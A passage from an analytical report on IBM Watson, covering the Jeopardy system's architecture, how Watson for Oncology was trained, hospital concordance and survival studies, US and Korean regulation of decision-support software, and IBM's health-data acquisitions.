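| Finding candidate answers | Database queries, fixed lists of countries and US presidents | Text search engines |
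| Scoring the evidence | Taxonomies, date and place reasoning, comparison of logical forms | Counts of shared words, popularity of the answer |
| Choosing an answer | None | Learned weights and a learned confidence |

Watson's symbolic parts influenced its answers. If a clue asked for an Asian city, geographic reasoning favoured Beijing over Sydney, and a taxonomy (a hierarchy of categories) could count against a candidate of the wrong kind. But Ferrucci and colleagues designed DeepQA so that "no component commits to an answer", and the final choice depended on learned weights. The Toronto mistake is good evidence of this, because a program that applied the category title "U.S. Cities" as a rule would have rejected Toronto.

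Looking up facts in a database, the most purely symbolic way to answer a question, could answer fewer than 2 percent of the clues. For a clue about the two states that border Florida to the north, the software could extract the relation borders(Florida, ?x, north) and query a database with it. Most clues expressed relations less regularly, and there were too many kinds of relation. Ferrucci's team estimated from 20,000 clues that even reliable detection of the most frequent relations would help with about 25 percent of questions at best. The team called DeepQA a "massively parallel probabilistic evidence-based architecture".

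An early experiment also shows that the system depended on learning. In 2008 IBM and Carnegie Mellon University tried DeepQA on questions from the Text Retrieval Conference, and it answered about 35 percent correctly. After the researchers added components from two older systems and retrained the ranking on conference questions, accuracy rose above 60 percent. Finding and connecting the components took only a few weeks, and the training adjusted the weight of every score automatically. Because the components and the weights changed together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

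The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Watson's DeepQA Architecture* points out that DeepQA could accept any component, whether hand-engineered or machine-learned. For one question, 100 candidate answers with 100 pieces of evidence each, rated by up to 100 scorers, could produce about a million numbers, too many for anyone to have written rules by hand for weighing them.

Ferrucci also described Watson as a mix of methods, telling Communications of the ACM that the breakthrough was how his team had integrated language processing, information retrieval, knowledge representation, machine learning and reasoning. Ten years after the match, he put more emphasis on the statistical side, describing Watson in Axios' *Looking back at Watson's 2011 "Jeopardy!" win* (2021) as "making linguistic predictions" without really deep interpretation. Watson is best described as a hybrid system that made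 its final choice of answer statistically. TechTarget was right that Watson contained symbolic reasoning, but the claim is wrong if it means that this reasoning chose the answers.

### Watson for Oncology

The cancer product is harder to classify. One reason to call it machine learning is that it was trained on labelled cases, which Suwanvecho and colleagues called its "ground truth", the usual machine learning term for such data.

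The product's faults also look like those of a fitted model. Taewoo Kang, the Korean surgeon, could not find out why it recommended a taxane, whereas a program built from written rules can usually list the ones it applied. Keikes and colleagues used "black-box" in the title of their evaluation. They used Oncoguide, a program that follows the Dutch guideline as a decision tree, to find out what the guideline recommended for each case. The bevacizumab error also suggests a fitted model, because one explicit rule against giving the drug to a patient with severe bleeding would have caught it.

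But in practice the product also resembled an expert system, a program that applies specialists' knowledge to problems in one field, because specialists supplied its medical judgements and corrected its output. The investigation republished by Scientific American called the product Memorial Sloan Kettering "in a portable box".

Training on invented cases is even closer to writing rules. A doctor might make up a 70-year-old woman with advanced colon cancer and poor kidney function, then mark one drug green and another red, which is much like writing a rule that begins "if the patient is old and has poor kidney function". But the case doesn't record which detail led to the choice, so the software has to infer it from the few other cases it has.

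*Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, a review, lists Watson for Oncology in its table of studies as a combination of language processing, machine learning and a knowledge base. Its discussion, however, uses the product to illustrate a weakness of symbolic AI, the need for constant updating. The description that best fits the evidence is a statistical model trained on expertise that doctors supplied by hand. It learned how to combine the doctors' judgements but had no other source of medical judgement.

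### The medical programs of the 1970s

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and others developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, was symbolic AI in the full sense. According to *Application of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Oncology*, it had about 500 rules. It asked the doctor questions about a patient with an infection, listed the bacteria that might be responsible with a confidence level for each, recommended drugs, and gave its reasons. *The Structure of the MYCIN System* describes separate programs for giving advice, explaining it, and letting experts update MYCIN's knowledge.

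Putting specialists' knowledge into a form an expert system could use was slow. Bennett and Engelmore's *Experience Using EMYCIN* called this a "well-known and crucial bottleneck" in building such systems. EMYCIN, a framework taken from MYCIN, let its users keep the reasoning software, but they still had to interview an expert for each new application, such as one that advised engineers on structural analysis. IBM had a similar problem when it moved Watson into medicine, because most of the doctors' work began after the general software was ready.

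MYCIN became a classic but not a routine tool. A National Academies report on technology for the space station praised expert systems for reasoning that people could understand, but noted that MYCIN was not in active use. Internist-1, also rule-based, contained only one physician's expertise. Both programs support the view that written expertise takes a lot of work to collect and is hard to spread.

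The abdominal-pain program from Leeds worked differently from the other two, although writers often group them together. *The iOSC3 System*, for example, names all three as the first generation of clinical decision support in a passage about expert systems. *Déjà vu in healthcare AI* (Wong, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Leeds program was a naive Bayes classifier, a simple form of machine learning. It estimated the probability of each disease from how often patients with that disease had each finding.

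A program like this can fail at a new hospital even if its arithmetic is perfect. Suppose 30 of every 100 patients with abdominal pain at the first hospital have appendicitis. Certain symptoms occur together in 80 percent of them and in 20 percent of the other patients. Of the 38 patients with those symptoms, 24 have appendicitis, or 63 percent. At a second hospital, only 10 in 100 have appendicitis. There the same symptoms occur in 8 patients with the disease and 18 without it, so the true probability is 31 percent, but the program will still give 63 percent unless somebody retrains it.

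The real program's accuracy fell significantly when researchers tested it in Copenhagen, which fits what Lally's team at IBM recalled. But the developers later trained it on larger and more varied data from several countries, and its accuracy varied much less between hospitals in studies of more than 15,000 patients.

The program's accuracy at one Scottish centre also fell from 78 to 55 percent over 15 years, ending below the average for resident doctors, whose accuracy had stayed stable. Susan Clamp, one of the original researchers, recalled that doctors gradually stopped consulting it on obvious cases, leaving it with the hard ones, which may explain part of the fall. The program had no written medical rules, so neither poor transfer nor declining accuracy is unique to symbolic AI.

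The Leeds team also ran a trial in eight British hospitals that separated the effect of the computer from that of the forms doctors filled in. After six months, structured forms alone had raised diagnostic accuracy from 45.7 to 56.7 percent. Feedback on patients' outcomes brought it close to the accuracy of hospitals with the full system. According to Wong and colleagues, the researchers concluded that better data collection and other changes in practice had helped more than the computer's advice. The choice between rules and statistics therefore mattered little in the one early program that researchers tested this carefully.

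### Edward Shortliffe and the Watson studies

Shortliffe, MYCIN's best-known author, also co-wrote the Thai study of Watson for Oncology by Suwanvecho and colleagues, which IBM Watson Health funded. The study and the book on the MYCIN experiments are both connected to Columbia University, which is among the study's listed affiliations and whose biomedical informatics department hosts the book. The Thai paper cites a 1979 evaluation of MYCIN in which infectious-disease experts judged drug choices without knowing which were the program's. The Thai researchers likewise hid from their panel of cancer specialists whether each treatment came from Watson or from a doctor.

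Shortliffe had worked on cancer software long before Watson. The MYCIN book includes a chapter he co-wrote on an expert system for managing cancer treatment protocols. His involvement connects the two generations through people and methods of evaluation, but it is not evidence that IBM built its product the way Stanford built MYCIN.

### Rules or hand-supplied expertise

Watson was handmade but not symbolic. It is easy to mistake for symbolic AI partly because symbolic systems are usually handmade. Richard Sutton, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, linked the two when he warned in an article carried by Scientific American that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake".

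| System | How it reached its advice | Where its knowledge came from |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | About 500 written rules | Infectious-disease specialists |
| Internist-1 | Written rules | One physician |
| Leeds program | Learned probabilities | Data on past patients |
| Watson, quiz system | Many scorers with learned weights | Existing texts and databases, old clues |
| Watson for Oncology | A model fitted to labelled cases, with corrections | Doctors at one hospital |

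Cancer programs that apply guidelines as written rules have often agreed closely with doctors, which contradicts the claim that rules were the problem. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* reports 99 percent agreement with tumour boards for EasyOncology, a decision-tree program, across 1,873 prostate-cancer patients. Agreement was 92 percent for OncoDoc2, another such program, across 1,624 breast-cancer patients. For Watson for Oncology, it ranged from 23 to 96 percent.

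That comparison favors the rule-based programs because the boards were often following the same guidelines. A decision tree for one type of skin cancer reached only 45 percent agreement. A fairer test came from the Lung Cancer Assistant, a British program that contained both guideline rules and a statistical model. On the same 4,020 patients, the rules exactly matched the doctors' treatment in 57 percent of cases, and the statistical model did so in 27 percent. With partial matches included, the figures were 79 and 76 percent. Agreement doesn't prove that the advice was good, but there is no sign here that rules made it worse.

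The work of supplying expertise by hand is a much better explanation. Specialists had to provide the expertise for each cancer and revise it whenever the evidence changed. Doctors in other countries often wanted different advice, and local versions would have multiplied the work. If each update meant reviewing all 13 cancers that IBM said the product covered by 2018, six updates a year would require 78 reviews, and ten national versions would require 780. The real numbers would be lower because many updates would affect only one cancer, but they would still grow with each added country.

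In a Korean study, agreement between Watson and the tumour board on colorectal cancer that had spread fell from 64.2 to 20.3 percent after changes in insurance coverage gave patients access to newer biologic drugs, because the software still favoured older chemotherapy. The review attributes this to outdated versions of Watson. But the study looked back at old cases, and the change came around 2013, when IBM was still developing the product, so it probably compared fixed advice with doctors whose practice had changed.

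Local versions had a more basic problem, because the hospitals with enough specialists to correct Watson needed its advice least. Nan Chen, who managed the Watson program at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Bangkok, told STAT that the hospital's oncologists followed Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer, so the hospital adapted the software. The doctors then saw little point in a program that repeated what they had just taught it.

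Still, the argument about expertise needs narrowing, because EasyOncology and Oncoguide also depend on people who write down what doctors should do. Their developers could start from published guidelines, which expert committees already write and revise for other reasons. When a guideline changes, a programmer can find the affected branch of the decision tree, and a doctor who disagrees with the advice can see which branch produced it. IBM instead had to keep asking a few doctors at one hospital for their judgements, which it stored in a model that doctors elsewhere could neither read nor easily correct. Guidelines don't cover every patient, however. In one Dutch study of Oncoguide, 92 percent of the disagreements with tumour boards concerned patients for whom the guideline had no recommendation. Somebody still has to make a judgement for those patients, and a program that includes it needs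 to show whose it is.

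## What the hospital studies measured

IBM and its customers mostly judged Watson for Oncology by its concordance rate, the share of patients for whom its advice matched the treatment the doctors chose. Published rates vary widely, depending heavily on what researchers counted as a match. Even the highest rate is not evidence that patients did better.

### How a concordance study works

Researchers took patients whose treatment a tumour board had decided or was about to decide, had each case entered into Watson for Oncology, and looked for the board's treatment in the list it returned. Most studies counted a match if the software marked that treatment green (recommended) or orange (for consideration), and a disagreement if it marked the treatment red or left it out.

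Some studies look back at old cases and others follow new ones. The better ones are blinded on both sides, so the tumour board decides without seeing the software's advice, and the person entering the case doesn't know what the board chose. Entering a case takes judgement, and somebody who knows the board's answer may lean towards it. Zhou, Zeng and Li (2021), in *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application*, combined nine studies and found that seven either did not use blinding or did not describe it.

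Agreement rates also depend on which patients researchers leave out. Tian, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team*, studied stomach cancer at a hospital in Qingdao, China. They excluded 63 patients whose cases the software did not cover and another 75 with incomplete records. Watson matched the clinical team for 128 of the remaining 235 patients, or 54.5 percent. Counting the 63 unsupported cases as disagreements would have lowered the rate to 43 percent.

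### How a long list raises the rate

Suppose that six drug regimens are plausible for a patient and the software marks one green and two orange. A doctor who picked one of the six at random would match the software half the time if both colors counted, and 17 percent of the time if only green counted. If the software marked all six green or orange, any of the doctor's picks would count as a match.

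Statisticians often correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement they observe with the agreement they would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

If chance alone would produce 50 percent agreement, an observed rate of 80 percent gives a kappa of (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60, which means the software achieved 60 percent of the possible improvement over chance.

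Kim and colleagues studied 69 colorectal-cancer patients at Gil Medical Center in South Korea. They checked whether Watson's advice and the board's decision each followed the main US guideline, and calculated a kappa of 0.255 for the agreement between the two, which they called fair. Kappa tends to be low when almost every case falls into one category, and here the board followed the guideline 97.1 percent of the time. The low value is therefore weak evidence against the software. But a high raw percentage of agreement isn't very informative either if both sides follow the same guideline.

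In the same study, the board's treatment was among Watson's green options for 46.4 percent of patients and among its green or orange options for 87.0 percent.

Comparisons between studies can mislead because definitions of concordance vary. Oehring, Ramasetti and colleagues (2023) warned of this in *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a review of 31 studies, 23 of them on Watson, but still contrasted a low rate of 48.9 percent in Korean colon-cancer patients with rates of 87 and 91 percent elsewhere. The Korean figure appears to count only green options, while the other two include orange ones.

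### Manipal: from 73 to 90 percent

The best-known result came from Manipal Hospitals in Bengaluru, India. S.P. Somashekhar, the chairman of Manipal's cancer centre, reported at a breast-cancer conference in December 2016 that Watson had agreed with the hospital's tumour board in 90 percent of 638 cases. The ASCO Post's *SABCS 2016* (2016) described the study as double-blinded.

IBM's *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care* reports that the software first agreed with 73 percent of the board's decisions, which were about two years old. After the board reviewed cases again using current evidence, agreement rose to 90 percent.

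Agreement rose from 73 to 90 percent after the board reviewed the cases where it had disagreed with the software. Targeted Oncology's *Computer Program Achieves High Concordance in Tumor Board Test* reported that the board changed its decision in 63 percent of them, which is consistent with the size of the rise. At 73 percent, about 466 of the 638 cases matched and 172 did not. If the board changed 63 percent of those 172 to agree with the software, that adds about 108 matches, for a total of 574, or 90 percent.

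IBM concluded that Watson had "stayed up-to-speed with the science". This is partly fair, since software from 2016 shouldn't be penalized for disagreeing with a 2014 decision that the same doctors would no longer make. But judging by these figures, the board seems to have reconsidered only the disagreements, so agreement could rise but not fall. If the board had also reconsidered the 466 matches and changed its mind about one in ten, the final agreement rate would have been about 83 percent.

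Somashekhar reported agreement of nearly 80 percent in cancer that had not spread and 45 percent in cancer that had, but 90 percent overall. An overall rate is a weighted average of its subgroups, so it cannot be higher than both. The researchers must have counted the subgroups differently from the total.

The subgroup figures most likely came from the first round and the 90 percent from the second. Rates of 80 and 45 percent average to 73 percent if a fifth of the patients had cancer that had spread (0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 45 = 73). That would be about 128 of the 638 patients, which is plausible because Zhou and colleagues counted 165 such patients across three breast-cancer studies, and Manipal's was by far the largest.

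The published paper, *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepulveda and colleagues, 2018), partly supports this. The overall agreement rate was 93 percent, made up of 62 percent green and 31 percent orange. Agreement for stage IV cancer, which has spread to other organs, was 86 percent, whereas the 2016 reports had suggested that Watson and the board disagreed about most of these patients.

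Norden, who wrote IBM's account, said of the 45 percent that "Watson wasn't wrong" and that the doctors had overridden well-reasoned advice because of a patient's individual circumstances. That can happen, but if every disagreement is explained this way while agreement counts in Watson's favor, no result could have counted against it.

### The other hospitals

Most of the studies came from Asia. Besides Kim's study, Gil Medical Center produced *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019), which compared the software with the board on advanced stomach cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* (Aikemu, Xue and colleagues, 2021) followed new patients at Ruijin Hospital in Shanghai. Suwanvecho and colleagues studied four cancers at Bumrungrad hospital in Bangkok. In Europe, oncologists at Rigshospitalet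 in Copenhagen ran a pilot in 2017.

| Hospital | Cases | Design | Green only | Green or orange | Who wrote or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manipal, India | 638 breast | Old cases, blinded, with a second review | 62% | 93% | Hospital doctors with current and former IBM staff |
| Gil, South Korea | 69 colorectal | Old cases | 46.4% | 87.0% | Hospital doctors |
| Gil, South Korea | 65 stomach | Old cases | 41.5% | 87.7% | Hospital doctors, including the director of its AI programme |
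| Ruijin, Shanghai | 250 colorectal | New cases, blinded | – | 91% | Hospital doctors, who declared no commercial ties |
| Qingdao, China | 235 stomach | Old cases, blinded data entry | 43.0% | 54.5% | Hospital doctors |
| Bumrungrad, Thailand | 313 pairs of treatments, four cancers | Blinded panel judged both options | 53% identical | 70% identical or both acceptable | IBM paid, and its staff co-wrote the paper |
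| Rigshospitalet, Denmark | 31 virtual patients | Pilot | About 33% full agreement | About 33% more in partial agreement | Hospital doctors, in a pilot with IBM |

The hospital doctors also had some stake in the results, since Gil had bought the product and was the first hospital in South Korea to use it. The Manipal researchers declared no external funding for the 2016 presentation but thanked IBM Watson Health for its help.

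In Denmark, oncologists considered the software's advice seriously flawed in roughly a third of 31 cases. They blamed its reliance on US guidelines and on American trials that Danish doctors often trust less than Nordic ones. With so few cases, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way, so the result shows a problem but gives only a rough estimate of its size.

Ruijin's 91 percent agreement comes from one of the better-designed studies, but the researchers reviewed disagreements while it was under way and sent suggestions to the software's developers, who adopted most of them. One suggestion was to stop recommending chemotherapy after surgery for patients over 80. Agreement rose in most treatment groups during the study. The later cases therefore partly tested whether the software had adopted Ruijin's preferences. That is useful for Ruijin, but it doesn't predict how the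 software would do at a hospital that had sent no suggestions.

Gil's stomach-cancer figures are harder to interpret. Choi and colleagues wrote in one place that the board decided before Watson analysed the cases, and in another that it considered Watson's advice when deciding. They also wrote that the software did not list a regimen based on the drug S-1, yet 19 of the 65 patients received S-1 alone. If the software did not list it, at most 46 patients, or 71 percent, could have matched, but they reported 87.7 percent.

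Results varied more for stomach cancer than for any other common cancer. In another Chinese study, agreement was only 12 percent. The software probably did not differ enough between these hospitals to explain a range from 12 to 88 percent, so the results must have depended heavily on local practice and on how the researchers counted agreement.

Pooling the studies doesn't remove these problems. Zhou and colleagues report 81.5 percent agreement when green and orange options both count. That figure covers eight studies and 1,807 patients, because the ninth study gave separate figures only for green options. Agreement on green options alone is 52.7 percent across all nine studies and 2,463 patients. The 81.5 percent also looks like an error, because the paper's counts by stage add up to 1,522 matches, or 84.2 percent. Either way, 1,000 of the 1,807 patients came from two studies led by Somashekhar,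 so the pooled rate mostly reflects one hospital group in India.

### Why doctors disagreed with the software

Differences in local practice explain many of the disagreements. Korean and Chinese doctors routinely treat stomach cancer with the drug S-1, but American doctors do not. In Qingdao, 55 of the 107 disagreements concerned patients who received S-1 with oxaliplatin. Tian and colleagues calculated that adding this combination to the software would have raised agreement from 54.5 to 77.9 percent. In a Chinese lung-cancer study, adding two Chinese drugs would have raised agreement from 65.8 to 93.2 percent.

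Some of these differences have a biological basis. Zhou and colleagues noted that more than half of Chinese lung cancers carry mutations in the EGFR gene, compared with about 15 percent in Europe and America. Drugs that target the mutation therefore suit far more patients in China.

Cost and insurance were another common reason that treatment differed from Watson's recommendation. Watson and the board both recommended regorafenib for some Korean patients with advanced rectal cancer, but the patients received older chemotherapy because the national insurer did not cover the drug. Three of Choi's patients turned down a drug that Watson recommended for the same reason. In China, some women with breast cancer started with chemotherapy because they could not afford trastuzumab.

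Patients' age caused disagreements between the software and the doctors. At Ruijin, the software recommended standard chemotherapy for patients over 80 when the doctors would not have given it. At Gil, it avoided oxaliplatin in patients over 70 because of the risk of nerve damage, while the doctors were willing to use it.

In a few cases the doctors knew something about the patient that the software could not take into account. One colon-cancer patient in China had a poor kidney test result, so Watson ruled out a standard drug combination. The doctors suspected a temporary problem, repeated the test a week later and gave the combination. Another patient had lung cancer and active tuberculosis. The recommended treatment could have made the tuberculosis rapidly fatal, so the doctors treated it first.

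Most of these reasons make a low rate less damning, because advice that is sound in New York can be unusable in Qingdao. But a hospital paying for the advice had little use for a recommended drug that its patients could not get.

### Agreement is not benefit

IBM was advertising the product with its concordance rate, the percentage of cases in which its recommendation matched the tumour board's. This rate doesn't show whether the advice is useful. If a board chooses the best treatment for 80 of every 100 patients, software that always repeats the board's choice has a concordance of 100 percent but helps nobody, while software that is right about all 100 has a concordance of only 80 percent and could help 20 patients.

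Kim and colleagues acknowledged that concordance does not represent a clinical benefit such as longer survival. Somashekhar told the 2016 conference that the Manipal study could not show whether Watson or the board was better when they disagreed. A later study from the same hospital, *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*, by Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, examined whether Watson changed the board's decisions. This is a better question, though a change in a decision is not necessarily an improvement.

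The Thai researchers came closest to judging quality. They set aside 166 pairs in which Watson and the treating doctor chose the same treatment. Four of the hospital's oncologists judged the other 147 pairs without knowing which option was Watson's.

The panel found Watson's option unacceptable in 75 of the 313 pairs (24 percent) and the doctor's in 47 (15 percent). In 28 pairs, both were unacceptable. If the hospital had always followed Watson, it would have replaced 19 unacceptable treatments with acceptable ones and 47 acceptable treatments with unacceptable ones. When both options were acceptable, the panel preferred Watson's 18 times and the doctor's 14 times.

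The study counted a treatment as "acceptable" if it was in line with Bumrungrad's own practice, which favoured the hospital's doctors. It also left out patients for whom Watson's treatments were unavailable in Thailand, which favoured Watson. Even so, this study is the most informative of the group, because it shows that the doctors made mistakes that software could have caught, and that Watson would have introduced more mistakes than it prevented.

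Researchers still use concordance to evaluate newer systems. ESMO Daily Reporter's *Is artificial intelligence a reliable partner for multidisciplinary tumour boards?* describes a 2026 study that compared ChatGPT with a tumour board in Hyderabad on 106 cases and found moderate to high agreement. The study was blinded and prospective, which makes it better than most of the Watson studies, but it has the same main limitation.

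### Survival

Two of the Chinese teams measured how long patients lived. In Qingdao, patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice survived for an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for patients whose treatment did not. Tian and colleagues presented this as support for the software.

This support is weak because the treatments were not randomly assigned. In the matching group, 21 percent of patients had stage I or II cancer, compared with 8 percent in the other group. Matching still predicted longer survival after the researchers adjusted for stage, but they could not adjust for everything that leads a doctor away from a standard treatment, such as a patient's frailty or lack of money.

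The paper also contains a good reason to doubt that Watson's choices caused the difference. About half of the patients in the other group received S-1 with oxaliplatin, which Tian and colleagues described as similarly safe and effective. If they were right, not getting Watson's advice did those patients little or no harm, and something else must explain much of the gap.

At Ruijin Hospital, patients whose treatment differed from Watson's advice died sooner than those whose treatment matched it. Median survival was 29 months in the first group, while more than half of the second were still alive when the study ended. Aikemu and colleagues thought that older age and more complex disease had probably played a crucial role in the difference.

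### Doctors who were not specialists

IBM's best argument was that Watson could help doctors who did not treat a particular cancer every day. McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues tested this in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* (2019) at a cancer centre in Hackensack, New Jersey, using the records of 88 women with breast cancer. Three breast specialists and ten other cancer doctors chose treatments for a selection of these cases, first without Watson and then with it. The software also displayed data from a company called Cota on similar patients. Some of the paper's authors worked for IBM or Cota.

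| | Chose a green or orange option without Watson | With Watson |
|---|---|---|
| Breast specialists | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Other cancer doctors | 75.5% | 95.3% |

The specialists hardly changed their choices, while the other doctors changed 39 percent of theirs. The researchers concluded that the software had improved the decisions of the less experienced doctors.

The study shows that Watson influenced the doctors, but it judged their decisions by whether they matched Watson's own list. Doctors who had just seen the list chose from it more often, and their choices ended up matching it more often than the breast specialists' choices did. For one 77-year-old with a small tumour, Watson recommended chemotherapy and two specialists chose hormone treatment. If the specialists were right, a less experienced doctor who switched to chemotherapy made a worse decision, but the study counted it as an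 improvement.

The breast specialist who had worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering chose Watson's green option 84 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the other two. The difference could be chance, but it is what one would expect from software that had learned the preferences of that hospital's doctors.

A larger Chinese study, which Oehring and colleagues included in their review, found that Watson had less influence. Ten oncologists chose treatments for 1,977 breast-cancer patients before and after seeing Watson's options, and changed their decisions in 5 percent of cases. Suwanvecho and colleagues cited the study as evidence that the software raised adherence to guidelines from 89 to 97 percent. Changing 5 percent of decisions cannot raise adherence by 8 points across all the patients, so the adherence figures probably apply only to some of them.

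### Selling without a trial

All nine studies that Zhou and colleagues combined were non-randomised. By July 2026, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* had gathered 26 Watson studies, all retrospective or observational, and still concluded that larger prospective studies of patient outcomes were needed.

IBM did not think it needed a trial before selling the product. Norden told STAT in 2017 that doctors accept many practices that nobody has tested in a randomised trial, and asked whether anyone had run one on parachutes. He thought that bringing the best information to a medical decision would obviously help.

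Parachutes need no trial because nearly everyone who jumps without one dies. Watson for Oncology could help only by changing decisions, and in the Chinese study it changed one in 20. Some of those changes could have been for the worse, as the Thai panel's verdicts suggest.

Cost is a better defence for not running a survival trial. Suppose that 70 percent of patients survive three years and that each decision Watson changes raises that patient's chance by 10 percentage points. If Watson changes 5 percent of decisions, overall survival rises by only half a percentage point. A trial would need roughly 130,000 patients in each group to detect that reliably, and no company would run one that large.

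A trial with doctors who are not specialists could be smaller. If Watson changed 39 percent of their decisions, the same share as in New Jersey, and the changes were equally good, survival would rise by 3.9 points. About 2,200 patients in each group would then be enough, or somewhat more if the trial randomised whole hospitals. IBM said it wanted to help hospitals without specialists, and a company of its size could have paid for such a trial.

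### Why regulators did not require one

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. When IBM began selling Watson for Oncology, the FDA had no settled rule for programs that advise doctors, although in 2014 it had proposed to leave most of them alone. Congress settled the question in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act, after lobbying by IBM and other companies. Under the act, software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions.

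| Condition | Watson for Oncology |
|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images or signals | Met, because staff typed in the test results |
| It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's details or guidelines | Met |
| It gives recommendations to a health professional | Met, because a doctor chose from the list |
| It lets the professional review the basis for the recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on the software | Doubtful |

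The fourth condition is doubtful because the ranking did not come from the attached articles, so reading them could not show a doctor why the software had put a treatment first.

South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety also let hospitals use Watson for Oncology without its approval, but for a different reason. The ministry decided that the software was not a medical device because it searched existing literature and guidelines and presented what it found. That reasoning fits the software's article search but not its treatment ranking.

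Those four conditions still apply in the United States, and the FDA interprets them in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*. The 2022 version made the fourth condition harder to meet in practice. The agency expects developers to describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they used and how they validated it. Under that guidance, IBM would have had to tell doctors about the invented training cases and the few specialists behind them.

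In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its reading of the third condition. It had expected exempt software to offer a list of options. It now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify for the exemption.

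A product that meets all four conditions needs no clinical trial before sale. A hospital that wants to know whether one helps its patients has to get the evidence from the seller or collect it itself.

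## What IBM spent and what hospitals paid

Between April 2015 and April 2016, IBM bought four health-data companies for a little over four billion dollars. The companies already had products and customers, and the price excludes the Jeopardy! project, IBM's research on Watson and the health unit's salaries, so it is not the cost of the whole Watson venture in medicine, though people often quote it as such. Watson for Oncology was small by comparison, and probably earned tens of millions of dollars a year at most.

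### How the four billion adds up

In its press release of 18 February 2016 announcing the purchase of Truven Health Analytics, IBM (2016) said that it would soon have invested more than $4 billion "to acquire and build" its health business. "Build" could include development costs, but Health Data Management's *IBM to acquire Truven Health for $2.6 billion* reported that, according to the company, the four purchases alone came to more than $4 billion. The known purchase prices are consistent with that total.

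| Company | Purchase completed | Price | Main business | Patient records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explorys | April 2015 | Not disclosed | Analysis of hospital records | 50 million |
| Phytel | May 2015 | Not disclosed | Software for following up patients | 45 million |
| Merge Healthcare | October 2015 | $1,036 million | Software for medical images | Not in IBM's count |
| Truven Health Analytics | April 2016 | $2,612 million | Analysis of insurance claims | 215 million |

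Truven and Merge together cost $3,648 million. For Explorys and Phytel, IBM published only a combined price of $1,210 million, which also covered ten other small companies it bought in 2015. If the total for all four was above $4 billion, Explorys and Phytel together cost more than $352 million.

Together they probably cost less than about $700 million. Six of those 12 companies, including these two, joined the division that contained Watson. That division accounted for 58 percent of the goodwill from the 12 purchases. Goodwill is the part of a purchase price that exceeds the value of the assets the buyer can list separately, such as software and customer contracts. Applying the same percentage to the total price gives about $700 million for all six companies. The four health companies therefore cost between $4.0 billion and about $4.4 billion.

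### What each company brought

Phytel, based in Dallas, sold doctors' practices software that identified patients who were missing preventive care and prompted them to come in. IBM (2015) said the software would also help practices meet new quality requirements that affected their pay.

Explorys collected hospitals' records and looked for patterns in diseases, treatments and outcomes, according to AJMC's *With Major Industry Partnerships, IBM Hopes to Impact Personalized Healthcare* (2015). Explorys had dozens of customers and data from many hundreds of sources when IBM bought it. A history published by Case Western Reserve University calls its collection arguably the largest store of clinical data in the United States.

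Merge, a Chicago company, sold software that radiology and cardiology departments use to store and view scans, as well as software for running clinical trials. Merge Healthcare (2015) reported sales of $212.3 million for 2014, down from $231.7 million the year before. It made an operating profit of $23.6 million, but the cost of its debt left it with a small net loss.

Truven was the largest of the four. It analysed insurance claims for more than 8,500 clients, including employers, insurers, hospitals and government agencies, to measure the cost and quality of care. Truven Health Analytics' *Supplemental Guarantor Financial Information* shows revenue of $610.7 million in 2015 and a net loss of $75.5 million. Interest on about $980 million of debt cost $74.2 million, so Truven roughly broke even before interest.

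Health Data Management's *IBM makes big bet on healthcare with Truven acquisition* pointed out that the private equity firm Veritas Capital had bought Truven three years earlier for $1.2 billion. IBM paid more than twice that. Truven had grown since then, partly by spending $109 million on other companies in 2014. The analyst John Moore of Chilmark Research answered "Value is in the eye of the beholder" when asked whether IBM had overpaid.

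IBM paid a high price for Merge and Truven relative to their earnings. In its last full year, Merge had earned about $41 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and Truven about $115 million. At that rate, the two would have needed 23 years to earn back what IBM paid, even if they spent nothing on new software. Goodwill made up 72 percent of their combined price, so IBM was mostly paying for what it thought it could do with the companies.

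### What 300 million patient lives meant

IBM said the purchases would give it data on about 300 million "patient lives". That total is the sum of the three collections listed by company in *IBM's $2.6B Truven Buy Makes Big Blue an Instant Health Analytics Leader* (Taft, 2016). In this business a "life" is a record (Fortune, 2016), so the total can count the same person more than once. For example, a woman whose employer used Truven and whose hospital used Explorys could be in both collections.

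Deborah DiSanzo, the head of Watson Health, told Fortune that IBM could combine and analyse claims, hospital records, images and genetic data. This seems to address Lynda Chin's complaint at MD Anderson that 10,000 lung-cancer patients were too few to learn from. But an insurance claim usually shows that a patient received a drug, not which mutation the tumour had or whether it shrank. Hospital records can contain those facts, often in the free text that Chin's team had found hard to read. To link treatments to mutations and outcomes, IBM would have had to match each patient's claims to their hospital record after removing the names from both.

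IBM spent the $4 billion on data that Watson for Oncology, its best-known medical product, did not use. The product's rankings came from cases that doctors in New York had labelled, so the data could not have improved its advice without a redesign.

### The costs outside the four billion

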